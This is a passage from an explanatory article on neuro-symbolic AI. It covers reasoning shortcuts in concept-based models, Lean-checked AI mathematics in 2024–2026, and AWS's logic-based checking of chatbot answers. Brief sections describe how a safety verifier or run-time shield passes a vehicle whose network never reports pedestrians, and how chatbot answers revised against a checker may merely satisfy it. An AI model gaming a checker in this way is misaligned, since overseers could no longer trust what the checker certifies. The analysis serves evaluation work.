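| Logic Tensor Networks | 66 / 5 | 77 / 35 | 82 / 46 | 72 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 89 / 44 | 36 / 59 | 60 / 61 | 45 |
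| Neural network | 57 / 7 | 72 / 33 | 93 / 44 | 47 |
| CLIP | 62 / 4 | 99 / 32 | 90 / 43 | 81 |

DeepProbLog had the most extreme result on the digit sums, getting nearly every sum right while identifying almost none of the digits correctly. On the traffic scenes, it lost 18 points when the emergency rule replaced the ordinary one, and Logic Tensor Networks lost 10. The plain network lost the most, but its result is harder to interpret because it has no explicit rule to replace.

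Bortolotti and colleagues chose these tasks because they allow shortcuts, so the scores show that shortcuts happen under ordinary training but not how often in practice, which the 2025 overview calls hard to gauge. rsbench also includes a program, countrss, that counts the possible assignments of meaning in advance. For a rule that three bits must all be 1, it found 6 assignments when the training data contained every combination. For a rule about whether the number of 1s is odd, it found 24, and with a single training example the number rose to 192.

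### Pretrained models as a source of concepts

A general-purpose model has usually learned what a pedestrian looks like before anyone gives it a traffic rule, which might seem to remove the problem. In their overview, Marconato and colleagues consider it plausible that pretraining on captioned images separates elementary concepts such as colour and shape, because a model needs these concepts to match images with so many captions.

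In the rsbench results, CLIP, a model that OpenAI pretrained on images and their captions, scored 90 for actions on the traffic scenes but only 43 for concepts. However, instead of prompting CLIP to identify the concepts, the researchers trained a classifier on top of it and then searched its internal activations for each concept with a technique called TCAV, which they warn can add noise.

A more direct approach is to prompt a model for the concepts, as Stein and colleagues did with handwritten digits in the previous case. They used other tasks as well to compare Gemini 2.0 Flash with networks trained through the rules by Scallop, a system similar to DeepProbLog. In one task, the program was a decision tree that identified plants from the edge, shape and texture of leaves in photographs. On this task, the best system trained through the rules was 31 percentage points more accurate than the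 best prompted one.

Much of that lead seems to have come from wrong concepts. The researchers asked people to check Scallop's descriptions of leaves that it had named correctly and Gemini had not. Most rejected its description of the edge (58.8%) and of the shape (60.0%). They disagreed so much about texture that it was probably impossible to judge from the photographs. By this check, only 16% of Scallop's correct answers in the sample were based on correct concepts. The figure was 14% for questions about scenes of simple objects and zero for questions about family relationships in short stories.

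These percentages come from questions on which Gemini failed, so they are weak evidence about Scallop's errors overall. Some of the wrong concepts had a different cause than in the driving example. When the program was incomplete or mistaken, correct facts led to a wrong answer, so training rewarded the network for reporting false ones. Stein and colleagues call both kinds of error symbol hallucination.

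A prompted model avoids this pressure because nobody trains it on the program's answers. It can still misread an image, and the 2025 overview cites studies in which vision-language models missed basic visual concepts. Newer models probably miss fewer, but only measurement can show that the error rate is low, and no theorem guarantees that a pretrained model's "pedestrian" means what the rule's author meant.

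### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts as well as the answers. If the labels cover every combination of concepts and the network fits them all, the concepts are guaranteed to have their intended meanings. But 21 yes-or-no concepts have about two million combinations, and even excluding the many that cannot occur on a road, there are too many to label. With partial labels, a flexible network can fit the labelled combinations and still get the others wrong. On BDD-OIA, adding concept labels raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 39.4 to 60.5 but lowered its action score from 71.4 to 68.2.

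Concept bottleneck models build this supervision into the design. These neural networks first predict concepts with human names and then compute an answer from them, usually with a simple weighted sum. They learn the concepts from labels and also learn the weights, so nobody has to write rules. The bottleneck models in rsbench had labels for only a few concepts (about 700 labelled examples in the traffic task). Their concepts were the best in the table, but their answers on the shapes and traffic scenes were the worst. Bortolotti and colleagues attribute the poor answers to the weighted sum being too simple for those rules.

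Learning the final step adds another ambiguity, because wrong concepts and a wrong rule can compensate for each other. The 2025 overview reports that these joint shortcuts can vastly outnumber the ordinary kind, and that even accurate concepts do not ensure that the model learns the right rule. Label-free versions get their concepts from a pretrained model, which avoids annotation but, as Marra and colleagues note, can import that model's mistakes. None of these versions guarantees that the concepts have their intended meanings without further conditions.

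Training on several tasks that share concepts can narrow the possible meanings of those concepts without concept labels. In the driving example, suppose the training data give the correct action under both the ordinary and the emergency rule. A red light alone now means "stop, but go in an emergency", while a pedestrian means "stop" in both cases, so the network can no longer confuse the two. Four of the 27 possible assignments remain. All four report every pedestrian and differ only in whether they also report a red light when a pedestrian is present, so the network may miss a real red light there or report one that does not exist.

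When Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on a few pairs of digits, its concept score was 0 with sums alone and 37.6 with products alone, but 99.8 with both. Combining tasks guarantees the right concepts if the combined rules leave only one assignment and the trained model fits all the labels. But someone has to find suitable tasks and collect answers for them, and it is often unclear which tasks would be enough. For the ambulance, they would need examples of correct driving in emergencies.

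Less demanding remedies change the network or its training objective. Processing each object separately eliminated the shortcuts in the complete digit task, but in a street scene another system must first find the objects. A penalty for failing to reconstruct the image from its concepts discourages the network from merging red lights with pedestrians, but not from swapping their names. Another penalty, which carries no guarantee, encourages the network to spread its reports over more concepts. It raised the concept score on BDD-OIA from 39.4 to 48.1 without extra labels.

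### Models that report their own uncertainty

If a system cannot remove the ambiguity, it can at least make it visible. In *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024) found that ordinary neuro-symbolic models are highly confident in their wrong concepts. On one digit task, DeepProbLog's confidence in its concepts differed from their actual accuracy by about 69 percentage points on average. Its confidence in the sums was off by only 2 points, so a user who looked at the confidence of the final answers would have had no warning.

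BEARS trains several networks in turn, each to get the answers right while reporting different concepts from the networks before it. One network might then call both pedestrians and red lights "red light", while another calls both "pedestrian". Averaging their outputs gives each label a probability of 0.5 for either object. Both networks still recognise green lights, so the average still gives "green light" a high probability when one is present. These probabilities show the user which concepts the rules do not determine.

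This reduced the error in concept confidence from 69 to 37 points on the digit task and from 84 to 58 on BDD-OIA. An error of 58 points is still large, and the concepts are no more accurate than before. Training time grows in proportion to the number of networks, and five to ten were enough in the experiments. A large enough collection provably reaches the greatest possible uncertainty about ambiguous concepts, but it may need as many networks as there are valid assignments, so the small collections used in practice don't have this guarantee.

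Uncertainty also helps people decide what to correct. In a task with coloured shapes, the researchers began with labels for ten red squares, then requested labels for the objects the system was least certain about. Concept accuracy exceeded 90% after 50 requests with BEARS, but levelled off at around 75% when ordinary DeepProbLog's confidence was used to choose the objects, no better than choosing them at random.

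A person can also correct a concept while the system is running, as with the misread digit in the previous case. Changing "red light" to "pedestrian" would stop the ambulance. But the correction applies only to that image, and the network will make the same mistake on the next one unless someone retrains it. People also need a reason to inspect the concepts, and a passenger in the original car would have had none because every action was right.

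### Traces and proofs that inherit the error

When the car stops for a pedestrian, its trace gives "red light" as the reason, even though there is no red light on the road. The trace is a faithful explanation in the sense used earlier, because the program did compute "stop" from "red light". Changing that concept by hand would change the action, as the rule requires, so the car would pass an intervention test. The argument for interpretability fails at its first premise, that people understand what the concepts mean, while the premises about computation and traces still hold.

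Formal verification has the same weakness. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the ambulance always stops for pedestrians. The verifier needs a definition of "pedestrian", and according to the 2025 overview by Marconato and colleagues, neuro-symbolic verification gets it from a trained network. If this is the network from the driving example, it never reports a pedestrian. The statement "whenever there is a pedestrian, the ambulance stops" is then true because its condition is never met, so the verifier will prove it even for a vehicle that drives at people.

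A shield that blocks unsafe actions at run time depends on the same reports, so it would let the ambulance through. For either the proof or the shield to protect actual pedestrians, engineers also need to know how often the network misses one, and measuring this requires images with pedestrians labeled by hand.

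## Computer-checked mathematics, from AlphaGeometry to the proofs of 2026

Mathematics avoids much of the trouble with pedestrians and red lights, because no neural network has to recognise the concepts. A mathematician defines a triangle or a prime number exactly, and a program can work from the definition. AI reasoning has also advanced further in mathematics than in almost any other field. In 2024 the best systems reached silver-medal standard at a contest for school students. In November 2026 a researcher at Anthropic used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, until then one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

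How strongly computer-checked mathematics supports neuro-symbolic AI depends on what each system's symbolic part did. That part can help find an argument, supply the feedback that trains the network, or certify the finished proof. In AlphaGeometry, the earliest of these systems, it did all three.

### AlphaGeometry: a network suggests, an engine deduces

Olympiad geometry problems often require an auxiliary construction, a point or line that the problem doesn't mention. AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, uses a language model to propose such constructions and a symbolic engine to draw conclusions from them. A textbook theorem illustrates how the two work together. Triangle ABC has AB = AC, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal.

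1. The engine applies its geometry rules to the known facts and adds every new fact that follows. It stops when it reaches the goal or runs out of new facts. Here it runs out.
2. The language model proposes a new point D, the midpoint of BC.
3. The engine tries again. AB equals AC, BD equals DC, and both halves of the triangle share the side AD. The two halves are therefore congruent, and the angles at B and C are equal.

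On a hard problem the loop runs many times. The survey *AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that the engine needs the language model because pure deduction cannot introduce new geometric objects. In *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, the paper that introduced AlphaGeometry, the engine carries out every deductive step. A bad suggestion from the language model therefore wastes time but cannot make the proof wrong.

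The engine also produced the training data. The researchers generated random diagrams, let the engine deduce whatever it could, and traced each conclusion back to the facts it depended on. If a proof used a point that its conclusion didn't mention, that point became an example of a useful construction. The language model learned from about 100 million synthetic examples and no human proofs.

AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 problems from past International Mathematical Olympiads (IMO), while the earlier symbolic program in the comparison solved ten. People can read its proofs, including the language model's contributions, which are ordinary lines of geometry such as "let D be the midpoint of BC." The proof doesn't show why the model chose D, but a reader can check the proof without knowing that.

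The language model accounts for less of AlphaGeometry's success than those scores suggest. AlphaGeometry's engine solved 14 of the 30 problems without suggestions from the model. The program that had solved ten used Wu's method, a technique from the 1970s that turns a geometry problem into polynomial equations. *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) tested the method again and found it much stronger. Combined with other classical techniques, it solved 21 problems, only four fewer than AlphaGeometry. Adding Wu's method to AlphaGeometry raised the total to 27. But Wu's method produces algebra, often with a huge number of terms, so its proofs are harder to read than AlphaGeometry's.

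*Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Le and Luong, 2025) reports that the second version of AlphaGeometry solved 84% of the IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, up from 54%. The researchers improved the language model, the engine and the search, and extended the formal language to cover 88% of the problems instead of 66%. Most of the remaining failures were due to the limits of the formal language, since the new system solved about 95% of the problems that could be stated in it.

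### AlphaProof: searching for proofs in Lean

AlphaGeometry's engine handles only geometry, but Lean, a programming language and proof checker from 2013, can express most of mathematics. A user states a theorem, such as that n + n is even for every whole number n, and then proves it with commands called tactics. After each tactic, Lean displays the current goal, which is what remains to be proved.

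| Tactic | Remaining goal |
|---|---|
| (start) | there is a whole number k with n + n = 2k |
| `use n` | n + n = 2n |
| `ring` | none |

The first tactic supplies n as the value of k, and the second does routine algebra. If the user had typed `use 2 * n` instead, Lean would have accepted the step, but the remaining goal would have been n + n = 4n. This is false unless n is 0, so no further tactics could finish the proof, and the user would have to go back and change the value of k.

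AlphaProof, also from Google DeepMind, automates this trial and error. Its network takes the current goal as input, proposes tactics, and estimates how many more steps each resulting goal will take. A search then explores the promising branches, much as AlphaGo explored moves. Unlike a move in Go, a tactic can split a goal into several, and the search has to prove them all. A proof by induction, for example, needs both a starting case and a step from each number to the next.

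To train AlphaProof, the researchers had a language model translate about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each one and learned from every proof that Lean accepted. Many of the translations were wrong, but this did little harm because AlphaProof could still learn from proving or disproving a mistranslated statement. For the hardest olympiad problems, AlphaProof also generated variants of each problem and trained on those before returning to the original.

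At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal result one point short of gold. The systems worked under easier conditions than the contestants. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the systems took up to three days on a problem, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

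### Language models that worked without a checker

A year later, at the 2025 IMO, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold, without using a formal language or symbolic search. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, within the contestants' time limit. The five included the geometry problem, which they solved without a deduction engine. Aristotle, a system from the startup Harmonic that writes formal proofs in Lean, also solved five.

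Research problems followed in 2026. In May, OpenAI announced in *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture* that an internal model had settled the unit distance problem, the question of how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had believed for decades that arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best possible, but the model found an infinite family of better ones. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the result came from a straightforward query to a chatbot. Outside mathematicians, not Lean, checked the proof, and they wrote a companion paper to explain it.

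On October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had posed about 4,000 problems, and that most results came from one fixed procedure that used about three hours of computing per result. About 45% of the papers came with Lean code. OpenAI has since withdrawn three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three included Lean code.

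In work of this kind, the model usually finds the argument first, and the Lean version follows. For ten results from August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* credits the company's system with the arguments and says that people helped to formalise them. According to Infobae's *OpenAI asegura que un modelo sin publicar refutó una hipótesis matemática* (2026), an OpenAI model refuted the exponential time hypothesis on October 16, and a Lean version existed one day later. The hypothesis is a conjecture about how slowly any program must solve certain logic problems.

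Language models have also become good at writing Lean. In the talk *Lean*, the language's creator, de Moura (2026), describes how a general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving translated zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and then proved the new code correct for every possible input. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), all experienced Lean users, say in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that AI is now remarkably good at proving theorems both formally and informally.

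Some developers still work in Lean from the start. AxiomProver, from the startup Axiom, translates a problem into Lean and develops the proof there while a separate checker verifies each step. Mathematicians then write the explanation, as Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes.

### Two results from November 2026

The polynomial Hirsch conjecture concerns linear programming, the mathematics behind problems such as finding the cheapest delivery schedule. The possible solutions form a polytope, a shape with flat sides, usually in many dimensions. The simplex method, a standard way of finding the best solution, moves along the edges from corner to corner. A polytope's diameter is the number of edges on the shortest route between the two corners that are furthest apart. A cube, for example, has six sides in three dimensions and a diameter of three.

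Hirsch asked whether a polytope with n sides in d dimensions always has a diameter of at most n − d. For the cube, this limit is 3. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but its diameter was only about 5% over the limit. Mathematicians then asked whether some polynomial in n and d always bounds the diameter. Kalai (2026) recalls in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that he led an online collaboration on the question in 2010. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released a proof that no such polynomial exists.

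In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, the optimisation researcher Sophie Huiberts writes that she believed the result before reading the argument because it had a Lean certificate. One consequence is that no version of the simplex method that visits only exact corners can run in polynomial time on every problem. She expects little practical effect, because the smallest polytope in the construction has about 10^(10^19) dimensions and real software shifts the constraints slightly, a technique that she and her colleagues had already shown to give polynomial time.

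The second result, the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, concerns quantum computers. It applies to a polynomial of degree d in many yes-or-no variables, provided the polynomial's values stay between 0 and 1 and vary by more than a fixed amount. Under the conjecture, at least one variable's influence on the value must be at least 1 divided by some polynomial in d. The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) proved the conjecture with a non-public Claude model and showed that this influence is at least about 1/d⁶.

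Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, explains why this matters for quantum computing. If a quantum algorithm looks up T pieces of data, its probability of answering "yes" is a polynomial of degree at most 2T. A classical computer can look up the most influential variable, substitute its value, and repeat until the polynomial is nearly constant. The polynomial's value then gives the answer, and on most inputs this takes only polynomially more lookups than the quantum algorithm. Quantum computers therefore have no exponential advantage on yes-or-no questions about random data. The result doesn't affect factoring, where the data have a hidden pattern.

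### What Lean checks and what people must check

Lean's kernel, a small part of the program, checks that every step of a proof follows from the axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, released about 17 million lines of Lean code for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He says the proof is far too long for any human to check. The non-profit that develops Lean ran the code through the checker and declared "full confidence" in the proof a day after his announcement.

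Lean itself can have bugs, and at least one has affected the soundness of its kernel. Programmers have written kernels in several languages because separate programs are unlikely to share a mistake. PSI's four final theorems passed two implementations with no gaps or added assumptions, according to Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026).

A person has to confirm that the theorem in the code is the theorem in the paper. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers a, b and c when n is 3 or more. A programmer might write this for all natural numbers a, b and c. In Lean, 0 is a natural number, so the statement in the code would be false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would discover this error because nobody could prove the statement.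 An error that made the statement too easy to prove could go unnoticed, as in the proof about the ambulance that never reports a pedestrian.

Sometimes the Lean code proves less than the paper's main theorem. Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, Xena found about 38 where the code doesn't state the main result, and OpenAI never claimed it did. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary.

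Checking a statement can also take a lot of work. Axiom's system has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, in an AI-written library that no expert is known to have checked in full. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded, because a mistake would probably have made the theorem false. Avigad and colleagues support large-scale formalisation but warn that a rushed effort would probably do lasting damage.

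These definitions play the same role as the learned concepts in the driving model, but they are much easier to check. A mathematician can find a mistake by reading the 5,600 lines of definitions, whereas nobody can find the meaning of "pedestrian" by reading a network's weights.

### Do hybrids or scale deserve the credit?

Gary Marcus counts AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof among the successes of neuro-symbolic AI. In a 2025 essay, *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, he extended the claim to language models that do better once they can run code. Marra and colleagues list AlphaProof and agents that use Lean as examples of systems whose neural and symbolic parts play complementary roles.

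In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton argued against building human knowledge into AI systems, using chess, Go, speech and vision as examples. His argument supports a different reading of the 2026 results, in which they came from larger models, more training and more computing time, and Lean was mainly a convenient way to check the proofs.

| Result | Finding the argument | Training the network | Certifying the result |
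|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry | the engine makes every deduction | the engine generates the examples | the engine's rules |
| AlphaProof | Lean tracks goals and rejects invalid steps | Lean decides which proofs count | Lean |
| 2025 olympiad language models | no symbolic part | not disclosed | human graders |
| Unit distance problem | none reported | not disclosed | mathematicians |
| Polynomial Hirsch conjecture | none reported | not disclosed | Lean |
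| Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | unclear | not disclosed | Lean and mathematicians |

The first column supports Sutton's view. Systems with handwritten geometry rules led the field in 2024, and a year later general models solved an olympiad geometry problem without such rules. Marcus has an even weaker claim to the unit distance result, because a language model found the argument and people checked it. For the Aaronson–Ambainis proof, PSI ran Claude inside its own research system, and Aaronson says he doesn't know how much that system contributed.

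The undisclosed training could shift the balance back. Marra and colleagues point out that theorem provers and proof checkers already supply feedback for training today's leading models. A model that writes proofs in English may have learned partly from the results of millions of Lean's proof checks. Comparing two copies of a model, one trained with that feedback and one without, would show how much it matters, but outsiders can't do this for the model behind the October papers.

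Lean is also hard for either side to use as an example. It defines what counts as a proof but gives no advice on finding one, much as the rules of Go contain no strategy. Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that scale with computing power, and AlphaProof uses both. In 2001 he also argued that an AI system can maintain its own knowledge only as far as it can verify it. His objection applies much better to AlphaGeometry's handwritten rules than to a proof checker.

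The evidence so far suggests that general learning was mainly responsible for finding the recent proofs, while symbolic checking was the main reason so many of them could be trusted so quickly. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls the problem that Lean addresses a "trust bottleneck", since no mathematician can personally verify every result they rely on. Without Lean, the hundreds of manuscripts that arrived on one day would have made this bottleneck far worse.

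### Certified proofs that nobody understands

A Lean proof is a complete and faithful trace of the reasoning. Every step is explicit and in principle anyone can inspect it, but nobody will inspect 17 million lines. A trace that long provides assurance that the proof is correct, but the case for interpretability needs a trace that a person can follow.

The papers that accompany the code don't always help readers understand the proofs. OpenAI's October results included a proof, with a Lean certificate, of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wrote the next day that humans had apparently understood almost none of the new proofs. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards this theorem for years. She found the paper, with its irrelevant citations and strange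 recursive construction, impossible to read without AI help. When she needed two basic properties of one component, she had OpenAI's model Astra assemble them from claims scattered through the text.

The Aaronson–Ambainis proof fared much better. Guy Blanc, Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan worked through it and released their own exposition within days of the announcement. They were unusually well prepared because they had proved a special case in August. PSI had told Aaronson of the result several weeks before making it public. When he wrote about the proof, he did not yet understand it himself, but he said he believed it because it had a Lean certificate and experts had understood it. Kalai reports that the mathematician Jesús De Loera is planning an online seminar on the Hirsch result.

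In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, argue that the purpose of mathematics is understanding. They accept that AI can solve major problems. Solving a famous problem used to be a good measure of progress, they say, because it required new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified until students could learn them. They argue that AI can now produce the solution without the rest of this process. They fear that a flood of "true/false" statements will do harm, and that ideas from AI will never become fully alive unless mathematicians develop them and pass them on.

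Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, expects these objections to seem weaker over time. His reply, published in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that standards of understanding have always changed. The human proof of the classification of finite simple groups fills thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Nguyen argues that a community may likewise have to interpret AI's proofs, and that this isn't necessarily bad.

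The exposition by Blanc and colleagues supports Nguyen's view, at least for a proof of moderate length in a field with experts ready to read it. It doesn't show that people can do the same for hundreds of proofs at once. Moshkovitz's experience also raises a problem familiar from language models' explanations of their own answers. An AI's explanation of a proof may be wrong even when the proof is correct, and Lean checks only the proof, not the explanation.

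### Why the method needs a formal test of success

A reliable checker makes a model useful even when most of its attempts fail. Suppose each attempt at a problem has an independent 1% chance of producing a correct proof. After 500 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%. Lean can pick out the correct proofs without human effort. Without a checker, somebody would have to find about five correct proofs among 500 plausible ones. The gain is usually smaller in practice because real attempts tend to share the same mistakes. A checker also helps with training, since every proof it accepts is a reliable example to learn from.

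Few other tasks have such a test. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. They had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research and write papers, which expert reviewers clearly rejected. These are first results, which they plan to update with newer models. But the agents came from the same generation of AI that was solving famous problems in mathematics, so weak general reasoning doesn't seem to fully explain their failure.

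Even in mathematics, formal checking has limits. Lean can check whether a proof is valid, but not whether the theorem was worth proving or the exposition is clear, which are the things the Fields medallists care about. Outside mathematics, software is the most promising case, because some programs have requirements that are easy to state exactly. For example, decompressing a compressed file must return the original, and a proof can cover every possible file. People can disagree far more about how to formalize most written rules, such as a company's refund policy.

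## Checking a language model's answers against written rules

Businesses write most of their rules in ordinary language, and many now use chatbots to answer questions about them. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division, sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks, which translates both the rules and the chatbot's answer into logic and uses a solver to compare them. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) described the method, and An, Bayless and colleagues have since updated the paper.

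### From a staff handbook to a verdict

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* uses the example of a handbook rule that employees can take parental leave if they work full time and have more than 12 months' service. Of the four steps in checking an answer against such a rule, the first two happen once for each policy and the other two happen for every answer.

1. A language model turns the handbook into variables and rules. Here the variables are `isFullTime`, `tenureMonths` and `eligibleForParentalLeave`, each with a written description.
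2. People who know the policy review the rules, test them and correct them.
3. Several language models (three in the published tests) separately translate the conversation into premises, which are the facts it supplies, and a claim.
4. A solver works out whether the claim follows from the premises and the rules.

The rule looks like this, with the "if … then" arrow written first:

```
(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)) eligibleForParentalLeave)
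```

An employee writes, "I work full time. Can I take parental leave?" and the chatbot says yes, without mentioning length of service. The premise is that `isFullTime` is true, and the claim is that `eligibleForParentalLeave` is true. The solver first looks for a case that fits the rules and the premise but makes the claim false, and finds an employee with 6 months' service. It then looks for one that makes the claim true, and finds an employee with 18 months' service. Since both cases exist, the finding is "satisfiable", meaning the answer may be right or wrong depending on facts nobody has mentioned. Without the first case the finding would be "valid", and without the second it would be "invalid".

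| What the employee says | Chatbot's answer | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Full time, 18 months | eligible | valid |
| Full time | eligible | satisfiable |
| Full time, 6 months | eligible | invalid |
| Full time and also part time | eligible | impossible |

The third row needs a second rule because the rule above determines who is eligible but not who is ineligible. By itself, it would leave the case of the employee with 6 months' service undecided. Most people would read the handbook as excluding everyone else, but whoever translates it into logic has to state that exclusion.

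For the incomplete answer, the service returns the translation, a confidence score and the two cases, roughly as follows:

- Premise: works full time. Claim: eligible for parental leave. Confidence: 1.0.
- The claim is true if, for example, the employee has 18 months' service.
- The claim is false if, for example, the employee has 6 months' service.

The developer's application receives this finding and controls what the employee sees. It might ask how long they have worked there, or have the chatbot change its answer to "Yes, if you have more than 12 months' service", which would be valid. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the service reports findings but does not block anything.

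A solver is more useful when conditions interact. An and colleagues give the example of a park that charges $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can buy credits worth $1 of admission for $0.60 each, but anyone who uses them gets at most 25% off. A 10% tax applies to whatever the visitor spends. A chatbot tells a senior that $35.40 is not enough to get in.

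The chatbot's answer is correct without credits, because the total is (37.50 × 0.6 + 10) × 1.1 = $35.75. With credits, admission rises to 37.50 × 0.75 + 10 = $38.125, but 15 credits cover $15 of that and cost $9. The visitor then spends $32.125, or $35.34 with tax. The solver returned "satisfiable" and gave the purchase of 15 credits as its counterexample. The 2025 models Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1 both accepted the chatbot's answer. Newer models may well account for the credits.

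### What the 99% figure measures

An and colleagues tested the service on questions about policy documents whose answers depend on conditions. They used 377 correct answers and 186 that the checker should not approve. They made most of the 186 by altering correct answers, for instance by deleting a condition. Nobody had reviewed the rules that the language model extracted. They ran each answer three times, which gave 1,689 decisions.

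| | Approved as valid | Not approved |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 169 | 962 |
| Other answers | 10 | 548 |

The main figure is soundness, which the researchers define as 1 minus the share of all decisions that were wrong approvals. The checker made 10 wrong approvals in 1,689 decisions, so its soundness was 99.4%. A checker that never approved anything would score 100%, so the researchers also report recall, the share of correct answers that the checker approved. It approved 169 of 1,131, or 14.9%. The other 962 received a different result, such as "satisfiable" or a warning that the translations disagreed.

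Of the 179 approved answers, 169 were correct, a precision of 94.4%, so about one approval in 18 was wrong. An and colleagues prefer soundness because their customers run chatbots that have thousands of conversations a day, and want to know how likely any one conversation is to end in a wrong approval. But a person who has just received an approved answer needs to know the precision.

Both figures depend on how often the chatbot is wrong. In the test, a third of the answers were ones the checker should not approve. If a chatbot were right 95% of the time and the checker's error rates stayed the same, out of 1,000 answers the checker would approve about 142 correct ones and one wrong one. It would leave the remaining 857 for the chatbot to revise or a person to handle.

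The main alternative is to ask a language model to judge the answer directly.

| Method | Soundness | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks, three translations | 99.4% | 94.4% | 14.9% |
| Automated Reasoning checks, one translation | 98.4% | 92.2% | 28.0% |
| Three language-model judges, unanimous | 98.2% | 92.4% | 32.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, extended thinking | 97.1% | 92.7% | 55.0% |
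| LINC, an earlier neuro-symbolic system | 99.9% | 98.7% | 6.6% |

Sonnet 4.5 approved nearly four times as many correct answers as the full service, with almost the same precision, but it made 49 wrong approvals to the service's 10. The service makes most sense where a wrong approval does far more harm than a delay. Sonnet 4.5 is no longer a leading model, and better models should improve both approaches, since the service also uses language models for translation. An and colleagues acknowledge that the altered answers may not resemble the mistakes chatbots make in practice.

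In the researchers' test, the service recognised 15 in 100 correct responses at its strictest setting, but AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", which most readers would take to mean 99 in 100. The announcement came before the paper and doesn't define the figure, which may come from another test. A later AWS post, *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock*, limits the claim to unambiguous translations, which excludes many of the hardest cases.

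A chatbot can use the findings to revise a correct answer that the checker did not approve. With policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%. The same checker guided the revisions and judged the results, so some of the gain could come from wording that happens to satisfy it. A separate test included 14 questions that the source documents could not answer. After up to ten rounds of revision, the service approved an answer to only one of them, while the panel of three language-model judges approved answers to nine and the other three methods approved answers to all 14.

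### Where translation goes wrong

If the rules and the translation are correct, so is the solver's verdict. When a result is unexpected, AWS tells developers who trust their rules to look for the cause in the translation. But translating the handbook into rules can also introduce errors.

An and colleagues found several problems when they formalised Ryanair's refund policy. The policy rules out refunds for passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated, but later lists exceptions, including for passengers whom the airline refused to board. The language model turned the two passages into separate rules, one making these passengers ineligible and the other making them eligible. The solver returned "impossible" and cited both rules, so the reviewers could see what to fix.

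Other passages had no single correct translation. Under the policy, passengers may be entitled to a refund if their flight is at least five hours late, but it is unclear whether this includes those who travelled anyway, and only the airline can clarify that.

Several hours spent reviewing the policy raised recall from 25% to 45.5% and cut wrong approvals from two to none, out of 18 answers that the checker should have rejected. The sample is small, and a checker that wrongly approves 15% of such answers on average would still make no mistakes on 18 of them about one time in 20. The researchers had also kept only about a third of the tests out of the review.

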